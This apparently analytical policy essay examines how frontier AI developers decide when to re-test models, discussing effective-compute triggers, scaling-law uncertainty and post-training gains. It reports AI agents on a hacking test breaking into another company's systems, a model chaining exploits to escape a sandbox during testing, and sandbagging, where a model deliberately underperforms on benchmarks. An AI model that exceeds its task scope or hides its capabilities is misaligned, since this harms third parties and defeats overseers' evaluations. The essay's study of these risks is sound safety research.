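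Even the EU Code's six-month deadline depends partly on a comparison of capabilities, because a developer can skip the update if the model has not changed. OpenAI says only that it "may" run the Code's lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed.

Releases are convenient triggers because the model is finished, the developer knows which tools customers will have, and the results can inform the decision to release. Testing at release suits threats that come from customers, but is less suited to the risk that someone steals the weights before release, or to risks from a model that already does research inside the company.

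The companies have partly closed that gap, since OpenAI's framework covers some internal agents and Anthropic has its 30-day rule. But Anthropic's rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research. If an internal model became much better at helping with biological weapons, the rule would not require a separate analysis until its public release.

### How OpenAI came to suspect a critical capability

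In August 2026, OpenAI concluded, without referring to effective compute, that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, reports that this conclusion was based on expert assessments and on several days of internal evaluations that had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

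"Critical" is the higher of the two capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than the lower threshold, "High".

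"Cannot rule out" is a deliberately low standard of proof. OpenAI acted without first showing that Astra could do these things. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

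OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated September 1, announced the result. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

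Experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it chained exploits to break out of the sandbox, the barrier meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is good evidence that measured capability can work as an alarm. The automated tests gave the first warning, OpenAI acted within days, and slower expert work settled the question before release. The case doesn't show that the compute rule would have failed. OpenAI did not publish Astra's effective compute, and testing at every doubling of effective compute might have given a warning earlier in training.

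Calendar triggers can also be too slow when capabilities change this quickly. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. By August, it had one it suspected was Critical. A developer that tested only every six months could have gone from High to Critical between two tests.

### What counts as "significant"

The obvious objection to the new rules is that their key terms have no numerical thresholds. Google tests again after a "material" increase, Anthropic analyses a "significantly" more capable model, and OpenAI covers updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains. In each case, the company that would have to do the work decides whether the term applies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the clearer process but objects that the framework relies on internal judgment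 with limited external accountability. For example, Google doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree.

Google's safety buffer also depends on the missing number. Google sets its alarms to go off when a model might reach a threshold before the next full assessment. But a later version gets a full assessment only if its capabilities have changed materially, so the buffer must be at least as wide as the largest change Google would not consider material. Without an estimate of that change, it is hard to see how anyone could check that the buffer is wide enough. Google says it may test more often or move its alarms if progress makes the buffer inadequate.

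Defenders of the new rules can point out that the old numbers were of little use to outsiders, as the case of Claude Opus 4.1 showed. Critics can at least challenge a claim that a model is not significantly more capable by running public benchmarks on it once it is released.

A developer can also make a comparison fairly clear without a number by naming the model it is comparing against. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risks for every later frontier model "clearly exceeding" that model's capabilities. Anthropic made this promise because it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research, and doing so required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. Under the promise, it could write the report without first settling whether a model had crossed the threshold. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February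 2026.

These replies show that a capability trigger can be specific, but they don't justify leaving the current rules so loose. A company could keep using its judgment and also set a fixed threshold, such as 7 points on a named index, above which it would always test. Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility creates a problem, since companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

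### When the tests run out

Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench was a useful warning about Astra, but the benchmark can't show whether Astra's successor has improved, because no model can score higher. A trigger based on change needs a measure on which the next model can still do better. Loss has an advantage because it can keep falling as models improve, although the differences become small.

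Developers can replace the old test with a harder one, as OpenAI did within weeks. An index makes this easier, because the scores of a few models on both tests can link the new test to the old scale. But the new test may be small. If it is scored on 20 flaws, each is worth 5 percentage points, so only a large difference between two models is informative. Beyond that, a developer needs experts, which makes the measurement slow and expensive again.

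Benchmarks can also mislead if a model does worse on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and lists as a research area. OpenAI proposes either finding elicitation methods that overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second response is safer, but it would make a trigger based on small score differences almost meaningless.

### Whether a test after training comes too late

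Heron 2 reaches 4x on day 40 of its pretraining. Google's current rule would require a change assessment only after post-training, which might end around day 110. For the 70 days in between, the company would have no fixed duty to test an increasingly capable model that a thief could copy at any point.

One answer is to run the same quick benchmarks on checkpoints during pretraining. In September 2025, Google mentioned the end of a pretraining run as another possible time for such tests, and OpenAI will choose a checkpoint to test if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint before running the benchmarks takes more work than reading off the loss but less than a full evaluation, and the results would show what the model can do more directly than the loss does.

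Astra partly supports this answer, because OpenAI found the problem before release, in time to protect the public from the released model. But the framework also requires safeguards against Critical capabilities during development, and OpenAI didn't have its internal safeguards ready in time. In April 2025, the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, still describes that update as a future task. By then, many of the company's projects involving Astra were on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

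Testing can itself be dangerous. In an incident that did not involve Astra, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened the isolation of its research systems. A developer therefore needs some sign that a model may be dangerous before giving it hacking tasks and the tools to attempt them. Pretraining loss can provide a rough early sign, because measuring it only requires the model to predict text.

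## Whether two teams would get the same figure

To use pretraining loss as a trigger, a developer has to convert it into a multiple of effective compute, which involves choices. Heron's developer calculated 3.4x for the Heron 2 checkpoint, short of a 4x trigger. Suppose the developer gives the same scaling ladder, models and test text to a second, equally competent and honest team and asks it to calculate the figure again.

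### Changing one choice at a time

The 3.4 is (0.30 / 0.25)^(1/0.15), which is Heron's loss above the floor divided by the checkpoint's, raised to the power of one over the exponent. Each row below changes one input. The last column gives the day of the 90-day run on which the developer would measure 4x and start testing.

| Change | Figure for the checkpoint | Day of the 4x test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4x | 40 |
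| Exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.15 | 4.6x | 30 |
| Floor of 1.65 instead of 1.70 | 2.8x | 52 |
| Floor of 1.75 instead of 1.70 | 4.4x | 31 |
| Loss of each checkpoint reads 0.01 higher | 2.6x | 53 |

The model is the same in every row, but the test date varies by more than three weeks. The developer has 20 days between the test and the end of a sixfold buffer with the original inputs, and eight days with a floor of 1.65.

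A second team that used a different floor would refit the whole curve, though, and the errors in the floor and the exponent would partly cancel. With a floor of 1.65, the curve that best fits Heron's four small runs has an exponent of about 0.142, and the checkpoint comes out at 3.0x, compared with 2.8x if only the floor changes. With a floor of 1.75, the exponent is about 0.158 and the figure is 4.1x, compared with 4.4x.

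Those figures start from Heron's measured loss, so the curve is needed only for the short step from Heron to the checkpoint. A team that read everything off the refitted curve would also add the curve's error in predicting Heron's loss, and would get 2.3x with the lower floor and 6.3x with the higher one. Measuring the last full-sized model's loss on the same text is an easy way to remove most of that spread.

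*LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with real models, after testing a change to how a language model keeps track of word order at five sizes from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Any loss floor between 0.3 and 1.0 fitted the baseline with a typical error below 0.006, but the compute multiplier at the largest size ranged from 0.98 to 1.12 depending on the floor. The 0.98 cannot be right, because it implies that the change made training less efficient, and the changed model had the lower loss at every size. Fitting several methods together with a shared floor did not help. The paper attributes the problem to the narrow range of scales rather than the number of data points.

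That spread is too large for a study of a 3% gain, but it would hardly matter to a 4x trigger. Within the ladder's range, even the choice of method makes little difference. Karypis and colleagues joined neighbouring points with straight lines. The more common approach, for which they cite Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is to fit a curve. The two methods' results never differed by more than 0.009.

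Heron is a harder case because it used 100 times as much compute as the ladder's top rung. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a much smaller extrapolation. Its ladder went up to models with about 6 billion active parameters (those a model uses for each token), and the final model had 23.4 billion. With tokens per parameter held fixed, that is a 15-fold step in compute, and the final model matched its predicted performance. Heron's developer could reduce its own step to tenfold by adding a rung at 10²⁴ FLOP, but that rung would take a tenth as much compute as training Heron.

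### The old recipe and the test text

Teams that start from different text disagree more. Gundlach and colleagues list published exponents for language models ranging from 0.092 to 0.154 and floors from 1.68 to 2.01. Heron's two losses would give a figure of 7.3x with the lowest exponent and 3.3x with the highest. A floor of 2.01 gives no answer, because it is above Heron's own loss.

Much of this variation is legitimate, because the floor depends on how predictable the text is, and the loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. A team can't simply use another team's exponent or floor. The Beam team measured loss in bits per byte, which removes the tokenizer's effect, and fitted a separate curve for each test set. Both are good practice, but separate curves give the developer several figures, and it has to decide how to combine them.

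The baseline recipe also needs to be described in more detail than a name and a date. Gundlach and colleagues used the LSTM as one baseline. This type of network reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. A respected 2017 recipe for LSTMs recommended dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In a small test, the best LSTM with dropout reached a loss of 6.5, and the best one without it reached 5.9. On the curve they later fitted to LSTMs, that gap corresponds to about an eightfold difference in compute. A team that followed the 2017 recipe would therefore have measured a much larger gain from the Transformer.

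Switching from loss to task scores can even change which recipe looks more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han compared the recipe of an open model called NeoX with the older GPT-2 recipe. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, NeoX scored worse on their ten benchmarks but had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages. Its multiplier would therefore be above 1 for a team that used loss and below 1 for a team that used the benchmarks. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmark scores, which is a fair reason to prefer loss when both recipes use the same data.

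### When the gain depends on scale

So far there has been a right answer for the two teams to miss. If a new recipe has a steeper scaling law than the old one, no single multiplier exists. With exponent a for the old recipe and b for the new one, and a shared floor, the multiplier at training compute C is:

M(C) = (k_old / k_new)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

Because b is larger than a, the multiplier grows with compute. Suppose Heron 2's recipe has an exponent of 0.16, compared with 0.15 for the old recipe, and a multiplier of 3x at 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, its multiplier is only 1.6x. A team that measured the multiplier in small runs and multiplied raw compute by it would expect Heron 2 to reach 4x on day 74. A team that matched Heron 2's loss against the old curve would put it above 7x by then.

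Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of growth when they trained three families of small models on web text: LSTMs, modern Transformers, and "retro" Transformers with four later improvements removed. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each family and fitted a scaling law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the retro Transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones.

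The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the curves to the 2017 level of compute on a trend line for notable AI models gives a multiplier of about 77. With the curves' exponents, the Transformer's multiplier becomes about 2.4 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute.

The gain from changing how developers divide compute between model size and data also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from replacing an influential 2020 rule with the Chinchilla rule of 2022 first shrinks and then grows as compute increases. They combined all the gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on the same trend line, and estimated that pretraining had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla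 rule a factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same years might be only a factor of 20.

The growth rate of effective compute also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a developer that trains ever larger Transformers with the same recipe. The recipe uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Its multiplier grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers, because they treated the gain over ordinary Transformers as constant. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as they assume, a 4x rule applied to the same series of models would require a test about every nine months with the LSTM baseline and every 12 months with the Transformer baseline.

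The slopes are solid evidence for the range of sizes they cover, but the totals are much weaker. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, the 3,360x total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves pinned to their results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million. An earlier version of their paper put the total about twice as high, at 6,930x, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes that earlier figure.

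The main objection, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI, is that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP while the extrapolation went up to about 10²³. The size of the effect might change over that range. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a constant multiplier is the wrong model but offers another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up compute. With fixed compute, they might find methods that make better use of small runs. If so, the past bias towards large runs is weak evidence of what a developer would find once it stops growing its runs.

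Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper understates the effect. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixtures of experts as a constant 2x gain, but the notes cite two other studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP. These two estimates conflict, because the larger gain is at the smaller scale.

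Some gains shrink with scale. Karypis and colleagues found that their multiplier fell from about 1.07 in the smallest model to 1.03 in the largest, and Wen and colleagues had seen the same with new optimisers, so a developer can't assume that small runs underestimate the gain.

For a safety trigger, scale dependence is probably a modest problem most of the time and a serious one when a developer changes architecture, as in the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The trigger compares recipes that are months apart. Even for the modern and retro Transformers, which are years apart, the exponents imply that the modern recipe's advantage grows by only about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute. The safest course is to match the new model's measured loss against the old recipe's curve, which gives a figure for that model without assigning the recipe a multiplier.

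### The spread in published estimates

Outsiders without a developer's ladder have to work from published models, and their estimates disagree far more. Epoch AI's summary covers the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, later work by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and three methods from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. All of them mainly cover pretraining.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
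|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| *Rosetta Stone*, main statistical model | 6x | 2x to 50x |
| *Rosetta Stone*, simpler regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| *Rosetta Stone*, direct observation | 10x | 2x to 400x |
| Scher | 20x | 2x to 200x |

Most of these are 95% intervals, but Scher's is an 80% interval, and the range for direct observation is the spread of individual estimates. Across the first range, better methods alone would take from four to 41 months to quadruple effective compute. That study's interval was originally much narrower, 1.8x to 6.3x, but widened when the researchers updated their data.

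In *Rosetta Stone*, one project gets 6x, 10x or 20x depending on the method. The result also depends on which models are used. The paper's estimate based on Meta's LLaMA 2 family is 4x, with an interval of 1x to 10x, so the data are compatible with no progress. The paper assumes that gains do not depend on scale, because there was too little data to test this.

A few models can easily distort estimates of this kind. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, or 244 million-fold in a year if sustained. Ho calls such results dubious outliers. The statistical models may also be biased because they treat all developers as equally efficient on any given date. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate in the 2024 study up to nine times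 slower.

Similar figures can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three sources that estimate the required compute or cost halves every eight, six and seven and a half months. It argues that these figures describe three different things. Two are about training, and each is misleading for a different reason. The third is about the cost of running models, which has fallen mostly because of distillation.

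A developer's own figure isn't necessarily off by a factor of 40, because the developer knows its compute exactly and can run controlled comparisons. The published ranges matter most to anyone, such as a regulator, who might use an industry average instead.

### Data gains without a fixed exchange rate

A better optimiser usually improves a model on all kinds of text, but a new mix of data can improve it on some kinds and make it worse on others. Suppose Heron 2's training data has twice as much code and fewer scientific papers. Its loss above the floor is 0.24 on code and 0.32 on science, compared with 0.30 on both for Heron. Effective compute is then 4.4x Heron's if measured on code, 0.65x if measured on science, and 1.6x if the two losses are averaged equally. A developer that measured it on code because it was worried about hacking would test at once, while one that used science because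 it was worried about biological weapons would see no reason to.

Filtering can have the same effect unintentionally. The Beam team tried a standard set of quality filters on the science, code and mathematics web pages in its final dataset, and found that they would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each field. A team that tested only on general web text might hardly notice the effect.

The amount of data matters as well as its quality. Beam's final run trained on 8.4 trillion tokens of code from a supply of 3.6 trillion, repeating the code 2.3 times on average, so the team limited the data in its small runs too. The Pile did badly in Patel and Han's small runs, but they expect it to beat the 2019 web collection at a larger scale because the web collection had only about 9 billion tokens. Forethought cites a study that found filtering helps small runs and hurts large ones.

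Distillation raises a question of accounting. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. If BERT took 100 units, DistilBERT took 3. Treating the two models as equally good, there are at least three defensible multipliers:

| Compute counted for the small model | Units | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 3 | 33x |
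| Its own, plus a tenth of BERT's because ten small models share it | 13 | 7.7x |
| Its own, plus all of BERT's | 103 | 0.97x |

The effective compute is the same in every row, since the units times the multiplier always equal 100. But the figure will be wrong if two departments use different conventions. If the research team reports 33x and the team that tracks chips reports 103 units, the product is about 3,400 units, or 34 times BERT's effective compute. With the opposite mistake, the small model appears to have 3% of BERT's effective compute, and a developer would see no need to test a model almost as capable as BERT.

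Matching performance avoids the accounting, but Ho notes that the concept of effective compute still only partly applies to distilled models, because distillation does not improve the best model a developer can train with its largest budget. *Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled models from its data so that it can relate capability to the compute of the final training run. Current models are harder to screen for distillation because their developers seldom say how they made them. Ho thinks there is some chance, for example, that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from the larger GPT-4.5.

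Synthetic data (text that another model wrote or rewrote) raises the same question about whose compute to count. The EU's legal total includes the compute used to generate the data, while the usual research count leaves that compute out. Synthetic data also makes loss harder to interpret. A model trained on worked solutions may become much better at solving problems but only slightly better at predicting ordinary web pages, so its effective compute would depend heavily on whether the test text contained anything like those solutions.

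### Whether one developer needs only one method

A developer can reply that its figure doesn't need to match another team's, because the trigger compares the developer's own models with one another. If it measures them all in the same way, a constant bias doesn't affect the comparison.

The reply is correct about the exponent. If the true exponent is 0.15 and the developer always uses 0.18, each reading of 4x is really 5.3x. If the developer measured its 6x safety buffer on the same curve, the buffer is really 8.6x, which is still wider than the interval. The companies chose their multiples as round numbers, so a consistent 5.3x may work as well as a consistent 4x. Repeated measurements can be very consistent. The Beam team found that it could treat any change of more than 5% in compute efficiency as real, and a 5% error would move Heron 2's test by about two days.

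An error in the floor is more dangerous because its effect grows as models improve. Suppose the true floor is 1.70 and the developer keeps using 1.65 but has the right exponent. Four successive readings of 4x are really 5.2x, 5.6x, 6.2x and 7.2x, so the real gaps between tests widen. The developer could catch the error by refitting the curve whenever it trains a full-sized model, but then it would no longer be using one fixed method.

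The developer eventually has to replace the baseline and link the new one to the old. If the gain depends on scale, so does the link. For the steeper recipe described earlier, the link is 1.6x in small runs and 3x at Heron's size. If the developer uses the small-run link for a full-sized model, measured growth of 4x is really about 7.4x. Such errors don't build up from one test to the next, because the trigger only counts growth since the last full assessment, but they do in comparisons over several years, such as Anthropic's old threshold for AI research of about 1,000-fold growth.

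Test text also becomes less reliable over time, because new training data may contain copies of it, which lowers the loss without making the model more capable. The Beam team removed its test text from all of its training data, and a developer would have to keep doing that for as long as it used the same test. If the developer changes the test because a new threat has become important, it needs another link between the old and new versions, this time from running at least one full-sized model on both.

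The reply also depends on a commitment to one method, which the policies did not make. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would explore different possible methods for tracking effective compute. That was reasonable for a new idea, but it means the 4x in the policy did not refer to a fixed procedure.

Even if each company measures effective compute consistently, their thresholds may not be comparable. Google's 6x step and Anthropic's 4x step could trigger a test after the same proportional fall in loss above the floor, if Google's curve had an exponent of 0.116 and Anthropic's had one of 0.15. Both exponents are within the published range, and neither company has said which exponent it used.

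## Whether gains made after pretraining can be counted

Even if every company used the same exponent, effective compute would leave out changes made to a model after pretraining. From October 2024, Anthropic defined effective compute for pretrained models only, which excluded reinforcement learning, tools, scaffolding and longer reasoning at inference.

The reason for this was practical. Loss compares models trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning trains a model for a different task, and the model can become a much better assistant while getting worse at predicting ordinary web pages. A search tool or more time to think doesn't change the model's parameters, so the loss stays the same.

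Anthropic counted these gains in months instead, and described putting them into one overall metric as an ongoing area of research.

### Converting improvements into training compute

To describe the kind of gains it meant, Anthropic linked to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. In that paper, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. The calculation has three steps:

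1. Measure the model's score on a benchmark with the improvement.
2. Estimate how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to reach that score.
3. Divide that by the compute actually used to train the model.

This is a compute multiplier based on benchmark scores instead of loss. Davidson and colleagues estimated it from published papers rather than their own experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an improvement beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on factual questions. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20x.

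| Type of improvement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20x on facts, maths and dates, none on translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | About 9x on several benchmarks, less on others | Up to 10x |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10x on a programming test | About 80x |
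| Choosing between answers | A second model rates 100 attempts | More than 26x on a maths test | About 200x |
| Fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5x on general science tests, more than 67x on hard maths | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning for these improvements typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The models were GPT-3, PaLM and others of their time, so the numbers are out of date. The last two columns still show that gains were not proportional to the extra compute used at inference. The tools used no extra compute at inference and produced larger gains than the step-by-step prompts did.

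Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the comparison models had not been trained in a way that made the best use of compute, which can inflate the estimated gain. Step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains when they checked it on newer models. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their technique does well. A very high figure may only mean that extra training hardly helps on that test, and if a model without tools can't do the task at all, the figure is meaningless. Davidson and colleagues also suspected that combining several improvements would produce a much smaller gain than the product of their separate gains.

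*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes further and lists reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This claim seems too strong for tasks older models can partly do, but right for tasks they can't do at all.

### What reasoning training was worth

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for one company's models and found the amount of compute at which the curve matched a reasoning model's score. It then divided that amount by the compute used to train the non-reasoning version.

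On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o1 gained about 9x in effective compute over GPT-4o, its likely starting point. Across several models and tests, estimates of the gain ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of about 10x. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the actual compute.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could roughly separate the effects of reasoning training and extra thinking. Epoch AI found that the two contributed about equally. Because such gains multiply, a tenfold gain would mean about a threefold gain from each. The estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. It also depends on how long the model thinks, and extended thinking made its outputs 10 to 20 times as long.

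Even a rough tenfold gain is a problem for a rule that measures post-training progress in months. In its policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improved models by about 3x a year, or 1.7x in six months. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take a little over two years, but it came in one step with reasoning models. It also exceeds the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

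A developer would not need to estimate the gain afterwards if it could predict it from the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for such a law in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

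R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute spent so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If Heron starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 1, it reaches 40% at C_mid, 50% at three times that compute and 56% at nine times.

The curve predicts well within a single run. When Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for an 8-billion-parameter model, the next 50,000 closely followed the prediction. But each curve holds only for one model and one set of problems, and its ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The old recipe could not reach 61% with any amount of compute, so the gain can't be expressed as a compute multiplier at that score.

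Results in one subject are also a poor guide to results in another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. The fitted curves predicted later performance better for some training data and subjects than for others. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly finds that the results of reinforcement learning depend on how the starting model and the problems interact, as well as on total compute. A developer therefore can't tell from the compute used to train its model on maths problems how much better the model has become at planning laboratory work.

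Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, come closest to a conversion into pretraining units. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, varying the compute for both stages. Their law adds the two contributions:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference RL compute)

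The function f gives the expected score after a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning (RL), and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in that amount. Suppose g is 6 percentage points for Heron, and that reducing its pretraining loss by 0.05 would also add 6 points. Then ten times as much RL raises the score as much as that fall in loss, which corresponds to a 3.4x increase in effective compute on Heron's scaling law.

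The chess results partly support a pretraining trigger. Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with lower pretraining loss almost always scored higher. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text. A developer that gave every model the same reinforcement learning could therefore rank them by pretraining loss, but developers have been quickly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning they use.

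The conversion also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Reinforcement learning steadily improved the chess models' chance of solving a puzzle on the first try, but for most model sizes it hardly changed their chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. Extra training that is worth 3.4x on a single attempt might be worth about 1x on 16. Both success rates matter for safety, because an attacker can run a piece of malicious code many times and keep the version that works, whereas a novice in a laboratory may get only one attempt.

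### Scaling laws for inference

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, put training and inference into one formula. They extended the Chinchilla law, with its terms for parameters (N) and training tokens (D), to a model that makes k attempts at each question:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

Here L measures how often all the attempts fail, so lower is still better. Because the last term is separate from the others, extra attempts lower L by the same amount for every model. That reduction is worth more training compute for better models, because lowering L further through training takes more compute as models improve. Suppose extra attempts reduce L by 0.05, and training follows Heron's exponent of 0.15. Matching that reduction through training takes 3.4 times the compute for a model whose loss is 0.30 above the lowest level training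 could reach, and 15 times for a model only 0.15 above it. A model within 0.05 of that level could never match the reduction through training.

The formula therefore allows a conversion only for a stated task, model and number of attempts. Roberts and colleagues fitted it to 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, on tasks simple enough for models of that size. The formula also covers only repeated attempts, whereas a current model is more likely to spend its inference compute on one long chain of reasoning.

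Only rough estimates exist for large reasoning models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses one by the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI considers the data behind this estimate limited.

### One model with several figures

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) reports enough results to work out how much the exchange rate varies between tasks. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each model, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on a larger model's answers to the same questions. One version learned from plain answers, given with the larger model's reasoning mode off, and the other from answers given with it on, with the reasoning written out.

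The table compares the reasoning version of the 3-billion-parameter model with the standard versions. The last column gives the reasoning model's effective compute relative to a standard model of the same size, interpolated between the published scores. This assumes that all the models saw the same amount of text in pretraining, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size.

| Type of test | 3B reasoning model | Nearest standard models | Size of standard model needed | Effective compute |
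|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple-choice | 75.6 | 3B: 72.0, 7B: 79.1 | 4.6B | 1.5x |
| Maths, multiple-choice | 70.9 | 7B: 63.9, 14B: 76.2 | 10.4B | 3.5x |
| General, open-ended | 64.7 | 7B: 56.4, 14B: 66.1 | 12.7B | 4.2x |
| Maths, open-ended | 55.4 | 14B: 53.6 | More than 14B | More than 4.7x |

With a 4x trigger, the 3B model would need re-testing based on its open-ended results but not its multiple-choice ones. Its multiple-choice figures were lower even though reasoning models wrote 10 to 15 times as much as standard ones on those tasks, compared with about 7 times as much on open-ended tasks. On the general multiple-choice tests, the 3B model therefore used the most extra inference compute for the smallest gain.

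Part of the gain came from fine-tuning on longer answers, which also takes more compute. Once Boizard and colleagues counted that extra compute, training a larger standard model took less compute to reach the same score in most cases. The figures also change with model size. The smallest reasoning model did worse than its standard version on general multiple-choice questions, which puts its effective compute below 1x.

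Larger models show the same kind of spread. Epoch AI found that the gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long thinking budget was four times as high on a set of competition maths problems as on GPQA Diamond (for example, 20x rather than 5x). About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no gain from reasoning (about 1x). A developer that calibrated its metric on multiple-choice questions, which are easy to automate, would probably understate the improvement on open-ended work such as planning an experiment.

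### The case of GPT-5

GPT-5 is the clearest example of a model that a trigger based on pretraining compute could have missed. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for either model.

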